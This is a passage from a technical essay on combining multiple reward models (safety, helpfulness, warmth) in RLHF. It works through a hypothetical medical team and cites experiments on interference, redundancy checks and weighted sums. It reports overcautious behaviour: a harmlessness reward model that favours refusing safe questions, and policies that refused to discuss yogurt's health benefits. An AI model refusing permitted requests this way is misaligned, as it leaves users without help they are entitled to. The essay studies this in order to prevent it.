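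Another response is to change the loss. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can restore some of the voting properties it lacks, including agreement with majorities. This would not help the medical team much, because the number of labels for each quality should not decide conflicts between safety and helpfulness. If 60% of the team's labels concerned helpfulness, a majority rule could favour the more helpful answer in every conflict, however dangerous it was.

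In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) instead propose letting raters mark two answers as incomparable when each is better in a different way. This records the conflict without making raters pick a winner, and the model uses it to infer several scores per answer. But they prove that no suitable model of such labels has a convex loss, so training can settle on a fit that isn't the best. A team that already knows which qualities it cares about can avoid this problem by asking raters about each one directly.

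### People, AI labellers and written rules

Asking raters more questions about each pair need not take much longer, because they spend most of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters who chose an answer and also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a choice alone. Collecting two verdicts on the same pair should therefore take much less time than collecting each verdict on a separate set of pairs. However, a rater who has just called an answer unsafe may then mark it down for helpfulness too.

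AI labels cost far less than human ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, labelling 3,800 comments cost $316 with people and $4.10 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Human labels can also cost more than they first appear to. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that crowdworkers judging what a pronoun referred to cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable ones, because the researchers had to discard many workers' answers. Neither task is much like judging medical advice, where qualified raters would cost more and mistakes would be harder to spot.

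People and models together seem to label more reliably than people alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which builds preference data for reward models, relabelled its own verified pairs in several ways. People without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time on one measure and 76% on another. A language model guided by human labels, including similar examples retrieved for each case, matched them 93% and 84% of the time.

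*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 both to advise crowdworkers and to inspect their work, after human inspection had become the main bottleneck in BeaverTails. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more than the crowdworkers did (83.8%). But the crowdworkers had seen GPT-4's suggestions, so the two figures are not independent, and if GPT-4 shares the crowdworkers' blind spots, it will miss the same errors when it inspects their work.

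An AI labeller can also judge one principle at a time, as in MORLAIF, which trains a separate preference model for each principle. None of these cost and reliability studies tests whether AI labellers become more consistent when the questions are separate, as Safe RLHF's raters did.

A written rule can also be part of the reward model's input. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads a safety policy along with the conversation, so the criterion is no longer hidden context. A team can revise the policy without collecting new human labels. To teach the model to respond to rule changes, the researchers had a language model write stricter and looser versions of each guideline. When they checked 100 pairs by hand, 85% had the intended order of strictness. Performance on unfamiliar policies varied widely, with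 F1 scores (which penalise both missed violations and false alarms) of 94.6% on one benchmark and 75.8% on another.

For the medical team, the easiest safeguard is to store the question and the guideline version with every label. The team can then pool the labels later and still separate them again, which it could not do without a record of what each rater was asked.

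## Choosing between separate reward models, shared ones and a single joint one

Once the medical team has sorted its labels by the question each rater answered, it can train independent reward models, a multi-head model or a joint one on them. The best choice depends on whether learning to score one quality helps or hinders learning to score another, and on how much computing power the team has.

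### What speaks for each design

Independent reward models keep the qualities from interfering with each other. If the team rewrites its safety guidelines, it can retrain the safety model and leave the other two alone, and it can reuse the warmth model in another product. *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (2024) made a similar case for small reward models that each cover one subject area. A developer with new data trains one more model and the router that chooses among them, instead of starting again. But each model learns only from its own labels, so if the team has 50,000 helpfulness labels and 3,000 warmth labels, the warmth model may be poor.

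A multi-head model can get more out of scarce labels, because scoring any quality takes some of the same skills, such as working out what the user asked and whether the answer addresses it. But the shared weights can also spread damage. Each safety label moves the weights a small step η against the gradient of the safety loss, g_safety, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. To a first approximation, the step changes the helpfulness loss by

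−η · (g_safety · g_helpfulness)

where the term in brackets is the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the safety label also improves the helpfulness score. If they point in opposing directions, the safety label makes the helpfulness score worse. Researchers call this interference.

A joint model is the simplest design to train and run, but the team cannot change its trade-off between qualities without training it again.

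### Results from 2022 and 2023

The oldest evidence on interference comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained joint reward models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, on the HH-RLHF data. Each training set had 42,000 comparisons, and the share of harmlessness labels varied across sets from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

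Models trained on only one kind of label, helpfulness or harmlessness, scored far below 50% on the other kind. Random guessing would score about 50%, so training on helpfulness labels had made the models tend to prefer the more harmful reply. This makes sense because when a user wants help planning a bank robbery, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one.

Models trained on a mixture did well on both tests, and the largest models were the least sensitive to the proportions. In a second experiment, raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers also mixed these labels with preferences about summaries, and large models lost no accuracy on either. Interference therefore seems to depend on which qualities a team combines.

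Bai and colleagues suggest that a joint model may learn to recognise the kind of conversation and apply the matching standard. Larger models would do this better because they are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. If they are right, the result holds only when the two kinds of label come from recognisably different conversations, as they did in HH-RLHF. When raters judge the same pair on both qualities, as in Safe RLHF, the two labels can contradict each other, and a larger joint model would only reproduce their average more exactly.

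Meta trained separate reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, on the grounds that one model might struggle with both goals. It tested each on pairs that it had kept out of training:

| | Safety pairs | Helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness model | 62.8% | 63.2% |

Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models each did best on their own kind of pair, but the safety model's lead on safety pairs was only 1.7 points. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all its helpfulness labels plus an equal amount of data from its safety labels and public datasets. Helpfulness labels made up a tenth of the safety model's data, which especially helped with pairs in which both answers were safe.

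The safety model also benefited from an extra loss term that used the safe/unsafe labels. Without that term, its accuracy was 63.7%, which would cut its lead to 0.9 points. The term helped more with spotting unsafe answers, raising the share the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%.

Meta reported no fully joint model trained on the same labels, so we cannot conclude from its figures that separation improved accuracy. If anything, they are mild evidence for mixing. The helpfulness model was closer to a joint model because it was trained on a broader mixture of data than the safety model, and it nearly matched the safety model on safety. The safety model was far worse on helpfulness. Even on pairs where raters had called one answer significantly more helpful, it chose correctly only 64.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the helpfulness model.

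### A direct comparison in small models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran the comparison missing from Meta's report. They started from six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels alone, its harmlessness labels alone, and both together, using three random seeds for each setup, which produced 54 reward models. They then tested all of them on public benchmarks where the reward model must score the better answer highest.

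Tanwar and Atanasova's main measure, retention, is the fraction of test items that the joint model got right, out of those that at least one specialist got right. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tests and 0.623 on harmlessness tests. They conclude that the two goals interfere substantially when one model learns both.

Retention is a very strict measure, though. Suppose the harmlessness specialist gets 60 of 100 items right and the helpfulness specialist gets the other 40 right. Together they get all 100 right, but a team could only benefit from that if it knew which specialist to trust on each item. A joint model that gets 60 right does as well as the better specialist and still has a retention of at most 0.6. In practice, a team would replace the joint model with some combination of the specialists' scores, such as a weighted sum, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not test any such combination.

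The joint model's disadvantage on helpfulness looks smaller when measured by plain accuracy. Its average accuracy on the helpfulness tests was within 2 points of the helpfulness specialist's for all six base models. On one set of easy instruction-following questions, it was slightly ahead, with 88.4% against 87.4%.

Some of the lowest retention figures, around 0.24, come from adversarial tests built to catch answers that only look helpful. On one of these tests, the harmlessness specialists averaged 74% and the helpfulness specialists 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool. But the same harmlessness specialists chose the better answer to the easy instruction-following questions only 18% of the time. A model that had learned to give low scores to any answer that looked helpful would produce both results, and a joint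 model would lose little without that tendency.

The joint model's gap was larger on harmlessness tests, but in the SmolLM2 family it shrank as the models grew. The joint model trailed the harmlessness specialist by 18.6 points at 135 million parameters, 8.3 at 360 million and 0.4 at 1.7 billion. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the gap fell from about 6 points to about 1. Among the GPT-2 models, the gap was 13.2, 9.2 and 11.6 points from smallest to largest, with no steady trend.

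The near-tie at 1.7 billion parameters is misleading, however, because the average hides large differences in both directions:

| Test (1.7-billion-parameter models) | Harmlessness specialist | Helpfulness specialist | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 99.7% | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Do Not Answer, should refuse | 91.7% | 13.5% | 41.2% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 99.8% | 12.8% | 98.1% |
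| XSTest, safe but alarming, should answer | 4.4% | 95.6% | 68.1% |
| Average of all eight harmlessness tests | 72.5% | 32.1% | 72.1% |

The harmlessness specialist scores refusals higher on almost every question, including safe ones that contain alarming words. A policy trained on it alone would refuse too often. The joint model is far better on those safe questions, but it scores the wrong answer higher on almost a third of the dangerous requests. The medical team would therefore need to check results on safe and dangerous questions separately. A specialist's excess caution is also less of a problem when the reward includes a helpfulness score, though how much less depends on how the team combines the two scores.

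Tanwar and Atanasova also looked inside the models for the cause. They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation in each specialist. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the joint model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Zeroing the neurons in only one specialist's set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

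That shows the shared neurons are important, but the model might use them for something neutral under both goals, such as recognising the topic. To test for conflict, the researchers copied activations from each specialist into the joint model's shared neurons. They scored each test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with 0.38 for random neurons, which is fairly good evidence of conflict. On helpfulness tests it was −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons, which is too close to zero to be much evidence either way.

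Even when the joint models ranked answers correctly, their scores were clustered more tightly around zero than the specialists' scores. Bai and colleagues also found their joint models slightly under-confident. Smaller score differences give the policy less incentive to change in spite of the drift penalty, so a team that replaces a specialist with a joint model may need to lower β.

The study shows interference in small models, but not whether it persists in models hundreds of times larger, which have more neurons to spare. Tanwar and Atanasova say limited computing kept them from testing larger models. The SmolLM2 results, like Bai and colleagues' earlier ones, suggest that larger models are less affected.

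### When qualities help each other

Sharing a network can also make both scores more accurate. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two kinds of output. One learned overall preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learned to predict numerical ratings of attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity.

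Joint training improved both the attribute outputs and the preference output. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and 40,000 preference pairs, the attribute outputs averaged 79.9% on the RewardBench benchmark, up from 66.0% when trained alone. Their accuracy on its safety questions rose from 54.3% to 83.6%. The preference output improved from 68.5% to 77.8% overall, and from 64.9% to 80.5% on safety.

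Part of this gain may come from extra data, since the shared network saw two datasets and each baseline saw one. A smaller experiment helps separate the two effects, because the researchers made its preference pairs from the attribute ratings themselves, so the shared network had no new judgements to learn from. The attribute outputs still gained 5.5 points on one dataset and 6.3 on another. The benefit was smaller when labels were plentiful. With 400,000 preference pairs, the preference output gained 3.5 points overall, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 86.7% to 85.9%.

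Zhang and colleagues also trained the two parts as separate models and combined their scores. When they used the combined score to pick the best of many answers, it did worse than the preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak and made the combined score less reliable. The medical team faces the same risk if it has few warmth labels, which is a reason to have the warmth score share a network with a quality that has more labels.

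Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that the attribute ratings, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference. That is reasonable for correctness and coherence, but harmlessness and helpfulness scores conflicted strongly on the two public datasets discussed earlier, so the theory doesn't support having safety share a network with other qualities. If a team puts conflicting qualities in one network, it should at least give each its own output. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, found that separate outputs for helpfulness and safety performed better than a single output on the same network.

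*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) takes sharing furthest. It passes ordinary preference pairs through one network and extracts many separate scores using principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data. The team would not need labels for each quality, but it would have to work out what each score measured, and perhaps none would correspond to medical safety.

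### Memory and computing

Using independent reward models used to require several full networks. At 16 bits per parameter, a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB of memory, so three take up 48 GB.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of that cost. It freezes a base model and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each task. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the adapter learns a correction:

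W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. If d is 4,096 and r is 32, the correction has about 262,000 numbers (2 × 32 × 4,096), compared with 16.8 million in W. An adapter that corrects four such matrices in each of 32 layers has about 34 million numbers and takes up 67 MB, so three adapters add 0.2 GB to the 16 GB base. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) does a similar calculation for six text classifiers and finds a sixfold saving, although its formula counts only one corrected matrix per adapter.

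*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found that LoRA roughly halved the peak memory needed to train a reward model and sped up training by as much as 90%, with comparable results. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a reinforcement learning system, can train several policy adapters at once on one base model, each with its own data and reward, though this feature is still experimental.

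Adapters save memory but not scoring time. Each adapter changes the network's internal state from the first layer it corrects, so three adapters need three passes over every answer, whereas a multi-head model needs one. A team can also share the early layers and train separate copies of the later ones. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), which models individual raters' preferences, includes such a design for comparison. It freezes the first 70% of the layers and trains a separate copy of the rest for each rater. With three qualities instead of raters, scoring an answer would take 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.6 passes' worth of computing.

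Freezing the whole network and training only the heads takes the least compute of the ways to keep labels separate. *IntelliAsk* (2026) does this to score research questions on several criteria, using heads that total 300 MB on a frozen 20-billion-parameter model. Because the shared weights don't change, a label for one head cannot affect another. But the heads can use only what the frozen network already represents, and a general model may not represent the difference between a safe and an unsafe schedule for stopping a sedative.

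For three qualities and an 8-billion-parameter base, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Memory for weights | Passes per answer | Can warmth labels change the safety score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full networks | 48 GB | 3 | No |
| Three adapters on a frozen base | 16.2 GB | 3 | No |
| Three heads on a frozen base | Just over 16 GB | 1 | No |
| Three heads on a trainable network | Just over 16 GB | 1 | Yes |
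| Joint model | 16 GB | 1 | It has no separate safety score |

Extra reward model passes usually slow training less than you would expect from their number, because the policy needs a pass for every token it generates, while a reward model scores the finished answer in one pass.

### A rule for choosing, and an experiment to test it

A sensible default is to train one adapter per quality on a shared, frozen base. This keeps each quality's labels separate and uses little more memory than a single model. The evidence that separating the qualities improves accuracy is weak for large models, so the main reason to do it is that the team can inspect, replace and reweight each score.

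The team should let two qualities share trainable weights when they seldom conflict and at least one has few labels. It can check for conflict with the covariance test, then train shared and separate versions, keeping the shared one only if neither quality loses accuracy on fresh pairs. In the sedative example, helpfulness and warmth rose and fell together, while safety moved in the opposite direction. The medical team might therefore train one adapter for safety and another, with two outputs, for helpfulness and warmth, which would take two passes per answer instead of three.

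A joint model is reasonable when raters gave one overall verdict and nobody expects to change the trade-off. The team should still report the model's accuracy separately on dangerous requests and on safe ones that sound alarming.

None of the studies above tests these designs on a large model with safety and helpfulness labels on the same answers. An experiment to do this could use one family of base models at, say, 2, 8, 70 and 400 billion parameters. One group of raters would say which answer in each pair is safer, a second which is more helpful, and a third which is better overall. The researchers would train separate adapters, a two-headed model and a joint model on the same safety and helpfulness labels. They would use a small set of the overall verdicts to choose how to weight the separate scores when adding them, and what proportion of each label to use for the joint model. They would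 then test the designs on the remaining overall verdicts and report results separately for pairs in which the safer answer is less helpful.

The test set would need many conflicting pairs. If two reward models disagree on 15% of them, it takes about 6,000 conflicting pairs for a 1-point difference in accuracy to equal two standard errors.

They should also run a second version in which the safety and helpfulness labels come from different prompts, as in HH-RLHF. If the joint model does worse because small networks lack the capacity to learn both goals, its deficit should disappear as models get larger in both versions. If contradictory labels cause the deficit, it should disappear only in the version with different prompts, where a large model can use the prompt to determine which standard applies.

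## Checking that the reward models measure different things

Separate labels and separate weights prevent a warmth label from altering the safety model, but they don't guarantee that the two reward models measure different things. If both mostly respond to how polished an answer looks, the medical team will get largely the same score from each.

### How separate labels end up measuring one thing

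Raters who like an answer overall tend to rate it highly on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. AI labellers have a similar bias. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a sentence that named a famous backer shifted a language model's judgements of business models by 12 to 13 percentage points.

A halo effect can make ratings of unrelated qualities correlate. Suppose safety and warmth are independent across a set of answers, each with a variance of 1, and raters add the same general impression to both ratings. If that impression also has a variance of 1, the two ratings correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If its variance is 4, they correlate at 0.8.

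Reward models can inherit human raters' biases. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that both people and preference models ranked AI images higher when they showed attractive faces. The bias was weaker when the question was about image fidelity instead of aesthetic preference, so careful wording helps. The choice of raters matters too. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts and AI judges distinguished between four criteria for summaries far more sharply than crowdworkers did.

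Reward models can also rely on the same shortcut, most often answer length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings of AI answers, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation. If safety raters and helpfulness raters both tend to prefer longer answers, both reward models can learn to score length.

### One dominant factor in Beam's ratings

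Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a strong case of this overlap. Every two weeks, people rated answers from the latest version of Beam, an open-weight language model, and from comparable models. They scored nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus, clarity and tone, and also compared answers overall. Reflection AI then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why ratings rise and fall together. It found one dominant "quality" factor, which had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference and so accounted for about 90% of the variation in preference (0.95 squared).

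Nine reward models trained on those ratings would probably produce nine similar scores. Reflection AI instead used one judge model, which considered all nine attributes and returned a single verdict. The medical team likewise has little reason to split helpfulness into separate models for clarity, coverage and focus.

Factor analysis can't show whether the factor comes from a halo effect or whether good answers really are good in several ways at once. The ratings also covered answers from several language models. If one model is better at everything, the attributes will rise together across models even if they conflict among the answers of a single policy, which are the ones training compares.

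The remaining differences between attributes may still matter. Coverage had the most weight in people's preferences when Beam was weak, but focus gained weight as Beam improved. Some of that shift could be noise, since it is hard to estimate separate weights for correlated attributes.

The analysis does not settle the question for safety. Raters marked safety "not applicable" unless it was relevant, and Reflection AI trained safety separately, with its own examples and reinforcement learning. A factor found in ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence about whether safety and helpfulness would be separate factors on questions about overdoses.

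### ArmoRM's 19 labelled outputs

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a multi-head reward model. They froze an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and trained 19 outputs on ratings from eight datasets. Five outputs concern code, and only one concerns safety, which was trained on BeaverTails' safe/unsafe labels.

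A second, smaller network reads the prompt and assigns each output a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A risky prompt can therefore give the safety output a large weight, while a maths problem can give it almost none. The final score is

R = Σ_k g_k(prompt) · r′_k(prompt, answer)

where g_k is the weight on output k and r′_k is its score after a correction for length. The researchers needed the correction because most of the outputs were highly correlated with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each output, choosing the multiple so that the remaining correlation was zero on a reference dataset. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from.

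That result supports the combined score, but not the labels on the individual outputs. An independent researcher audited the labels in 2026, and the results depended heavily on the test data. An output passed if it chose the human-preferred answer at least 65% of the time and also met two statistical criteria. Only 1 of the 19 outputs passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 passed on pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings by attribute.

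The helpfulness output picked the preferred answer in only 43% of the HH-RLHF pairs, which probably reflects the test more than the model. The auditor took the first 800 pairs without separating the helpfulness comparisons from the harmlessness ones. If most of those pairs were about harm, an accurate helpfulness score might pick the preferred answer just as rarely.

More seriously, the audit reports results for outputs called "harmlessness", "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", none of which appear in the developers' list, so at least some of its labels are wrong. This doesn't affect the number of outputs that passed, but it makes the audit's findings about the "safety" output unreliable.

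The most useful test covered qualities that ArmoRM does score. The auditor selected HelpSteer2 pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and by no more than 1 on each of the other four. On pairs chosen for verbosity, the verbosity output was right 95% of the time, compared with 39% on HH-RLHF. On pairs chosen for helpfulness, the helpfulness output was right only 67% of the time. Four other outputs did slightly better on those pairs, but with 200 pairs, a gap of 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance.

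### Reading rank agreement

Two reward models can be compared without any human labels by counting how often they put a pair of answers in the same order. This is how *Which Preferences to Train On?* measured the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness in October 2026. Agreement of 100% means identical rankings, 50% means the models are nearly independent, and lower values mean they conflict. If the two scores have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ,

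agreement = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.95 therefore gives 90% agreement, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 67%. The measured figures were all below half:

| Reward models | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26% on both datasets |
| Humour and helpfulness | 36% and 38% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | 44% |

Two reward models can have low agreement and still measure the same thing. At 0% agreement, one model's ranking is the reverse of the other's, so the second model adds no information. A harmlessness model that rewards refusing and a helpfulness model that rewards answering would come close to this. The same study found signs of the problem on HH-RLHF, where policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded those refusals, while a different harmlessness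 model penalised them.

Agreement near 50% is ambiguous too, because a model that produces random scores would also agree with any other model half the time.

### Four checks for the medical team

The team should start with correlations among its own policy's answers, calculated within each prompt. The samples it drew to predict conflicts with the covariance law will do. Noise can hide redundancy, so it helps to train each reward model twice, on separate halves of its labels, and see how well the twins agree. Dividing the correlation between two qualities by the square root of the product of the twins' correlations estimates what it would be without noise:

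corrected correlation = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ · r₂₂)

If safety and helpfulness scores correlate at 0.6, the correlation corrected for noise depends on how well each model agrees with a second model trained for the same objective. If that agreement is only 0.65, the corrected correlation is 0.92 and the two scores are nearly redundant. If it is 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.67. The formula assumes independent errors, so it does not remove correlation caused by a shared preference for length.

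Next, the team needs pairs of answers that differ in only one quality. An editor could take a correct but stiff answer about a double dose of painkillers and make it kinder without changing the medical content, then take another answer and change only the dosage, making it wrong. The safety model should score the answer with the wrong dosage lower than its original and give the kind and stiff versions about the same score. The warmth model should score the kinder version higher and give about the same score to the answers that differ only in dosage.

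The third check uses pairs of answers that are nearly equal in length, say within 10% of each other. If the safety model is right on 80% of all pairs but only 60% of these, it was probably relying on length. The matched pairs may also be harder for other reasons, so the team should also measure how often choosing the longer answer is right on the full set.

Finally, the team can probe each model for each quality. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced MRMBench, which does this for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It freezes a reward model, takes the network's internal state at the end of an answer, and trains a small classifier to predict that answer's label on one quality. No reward model ranked high on all six. RM-Gemma-2B, for example, reached 71.7% on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness.

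These accuracies are hard to interpret without a baseline. Five of the models score exactly 90.9% on the easier complexity test, which suggests that their classifiers always guessed the most common label. Another reward model also scores exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, so that figure may mean the classifier found nothing useful.

The researchers also trained policies with ten reward models and found that probe accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the policy's win rate on every quality. But the reward models differed only in their base model and amount of training data, and more data may have improved probe accuracy and win rates on all the qualities at once.

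A probe can find information in a reward model that doesn't affect its score. Adapters on a shared base model will all contain much of the same information, so the team should also test the scores themselves. If safety scores rise with warmth among answers that raters judged equally safe, the safety model is partly scoring warmth.

### Measuring conflict inside a shared network

If one network scores several qualities, the team can also test whether further training on one lowers accuracy on the others. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define a measure of this in *Hummer*, called Alignment Dimension Conflict. They train one reward model on all the labels, copy it for each quality, and train each copy further on that quality alone. They then square each loss of accuracy on the other qualities, count gains as zero, and average the results.

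For example, suppose extra safety training lowers helpfulness by 6 points and warmth by 2. The average of the squared drops is (36 + 4)/2 = 20. Extra helpfulness training lowers safety by 8 points and improves warmth, which counts as zero, so its average is (64 + 0)/2 = 32. Extra warmth training lowers safety by 2 points and improves helpfulness, so its average is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The conflict score is the average of these three results, 18.

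A low score could mean that the qualities are independent or that they are redundant, because the measure discards gains. The team should keep the full table of changes, because gains in both directions would suggest that models learn much the same thing from the two sets of labels.

### Ratings that are too spread out

A score may be poor if its ratings have high entropy, meaning they are spread almost evenly across the possible values. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate answers on ten safety rules, covering matters such as discrimination and privacy, and calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which answer people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

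The researchers suggest that widely spread ratings resemble random guessing. Their method gives rule k a weight proportional to

e^(−H_k/τ)

where H_k is the rule's entropy and τ, set to 2, controls how strongly the method penalises it. On a five-point scale, evenly spread ratings have an entropy of 1.61. If 90% of ratings fall on one level and the rest are spread evenly, the entropy is 0.46, and the rule gets about 1.8 times as much weight. This raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions to 88.5%, from 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with a prompt-dependent network like ArmoRM's.

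Entropy is still an unreliable guide to how useful any single rule is. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy but predicts nothing, while one that spreads its ratings evenly could rank every pair correctly. The paper's proof that high-entropy rules should get little weight assumes that they do not rate better answers higher, which is the point in question. The medical team should inspect any score with high entropy, but set its weight by its accuracy on fresh labels.

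### What to do with two redundant models

Adding redundant scores together can do harm. In the sedative example, training on safety plus helpfulness with equal weights raises safety at a rate of 0.095 − 0.07 = 0.025. If a team adds a "thoroughness" model that turns out to duplicate the helpfulness scores, it unintentionally doubles the weight on helpfulness. The rate becomes 0.095 − 0.14 = −0.045, so safety falls.

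The remedy depends on the cause. If both models reward length, the team can collect length-matched labels or subtract the length effect as ArmoRM does, and then check the correction on its own policy's answers. Subtracting too much would penalise answers that are longer because they include a necessary warning. If the cause is a halo effect, a different group of raters should judge each quality, with instructions that include examples of answers that are good on one quality and bad on the other.

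If the two qualities really rise and fall together, the team can pool their labels in one model, or average the two scores and give the average a single weight. Averaging also reduces noise. Alternatively, the team can train on one score and monitor the other, repeating the checks as the policy changes.

A moderate correlation between two reward models is not enough reason to merge them. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five grading criteria correlated at about 0.60 on average, yet each added distinct information about whether the work was acceptable. Merging a safety model needs the most caution, because its scores could agree with a helpfulness model's on thousands of ordinary questions and differ only on the few where a wrong answer could injure someone. The team should merge the two only if their scores also agree on those few questions.

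## Combining the scores into one number

If the medical team's safety and helpfulness models pass those checks, the team has to choose a formula that combines the two scores into one reward. Most teams would start with a weighted sum.

### What separate scores add to a weighted sum

Ideally, training with a drift penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(R/β), where R is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. R is a single number for each answer, and it doesn't matter how the team computed it. If the team combines scores from separate models as 2 × safety + helpfulness, a joint model that gave each answer the same total as this formula would lead to the same best policy. The joint model's totals could also be off by a constant on each prompt, because the constant would multiply every answer's probability by the same factor and cancel out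 in the rescaling. The same reasoning applies to products, minimums and any other formula applied to finished scores.

Separating the reward models therefore can't by itself produce a better policy. Separate models help if their combined score is more accurate than a joint model's, or if the team later wants to change the weights or needs to find out which quality caused a problem.

Training depends on the accuracy of the total score. If the safety and helpfulness models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 each, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. Giving safety a weight of 3 raises this to about 0.63, because the weight also multiplies the safety model's error. A joint model that predicted the same total with a smaller error would be better for training, even if each separate model were good at its own task.

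Changing the reward weights normally means retraining the policy, but *Rewarded soups* (2023) avoids this by training one policy per reward and then averaging the policies' network weights in the proportions the user wants. The method matches direct training only if the averaged policies are close to the best available trade-offs, which the paper supports with experiments but does not prove in general.

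### Whether sums miss some trade-offs

Critics of weighted sums, including Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), say that some good trade-offs can't be reached whatever weights a developer picks. For average scores, this is true only if something limits the policy.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one average score without lowering another. Suppose one policy averages 0.9 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, and another averages 1.0 and 0.1. A third policy that assigns each answer the mean of their probabilities averages 0.95 and 0.4, halfway between them. Weighting the two policies differently gives any other point on the line between them. The same is true of any two policies, so the achievable pairs of averages form a convex set. At any point on the edge of a convex set, a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the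 weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set is also convex when an agent takes many steps and its choices affect what happens next. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregular in that case. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, showed that the set has flat faces and corners, and that the result fails for deterministic policies, which always make the same choice in the same situation.

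The sedative question shows why. The full instructions (answer A) score 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, and the explanation of risks with a useful next step (answer B) scores 0.9 and 0.7. Suppose another answer, E, gives part of the schedule and scores 0.5 and 0.75. No single answer beats E on both qualities, but no weights make E the best, because it beats A only if safety has more than half the weight of helpfulness and beats B only if safety has less than one-eighth. A policy that gives A 57% of the time and B otherwise matches E's average safety and has a higher average helpfulness, 0.81. If the team's product always returns the single most likely answer, it can't use that mixture, and changing the weights won't make it select E.

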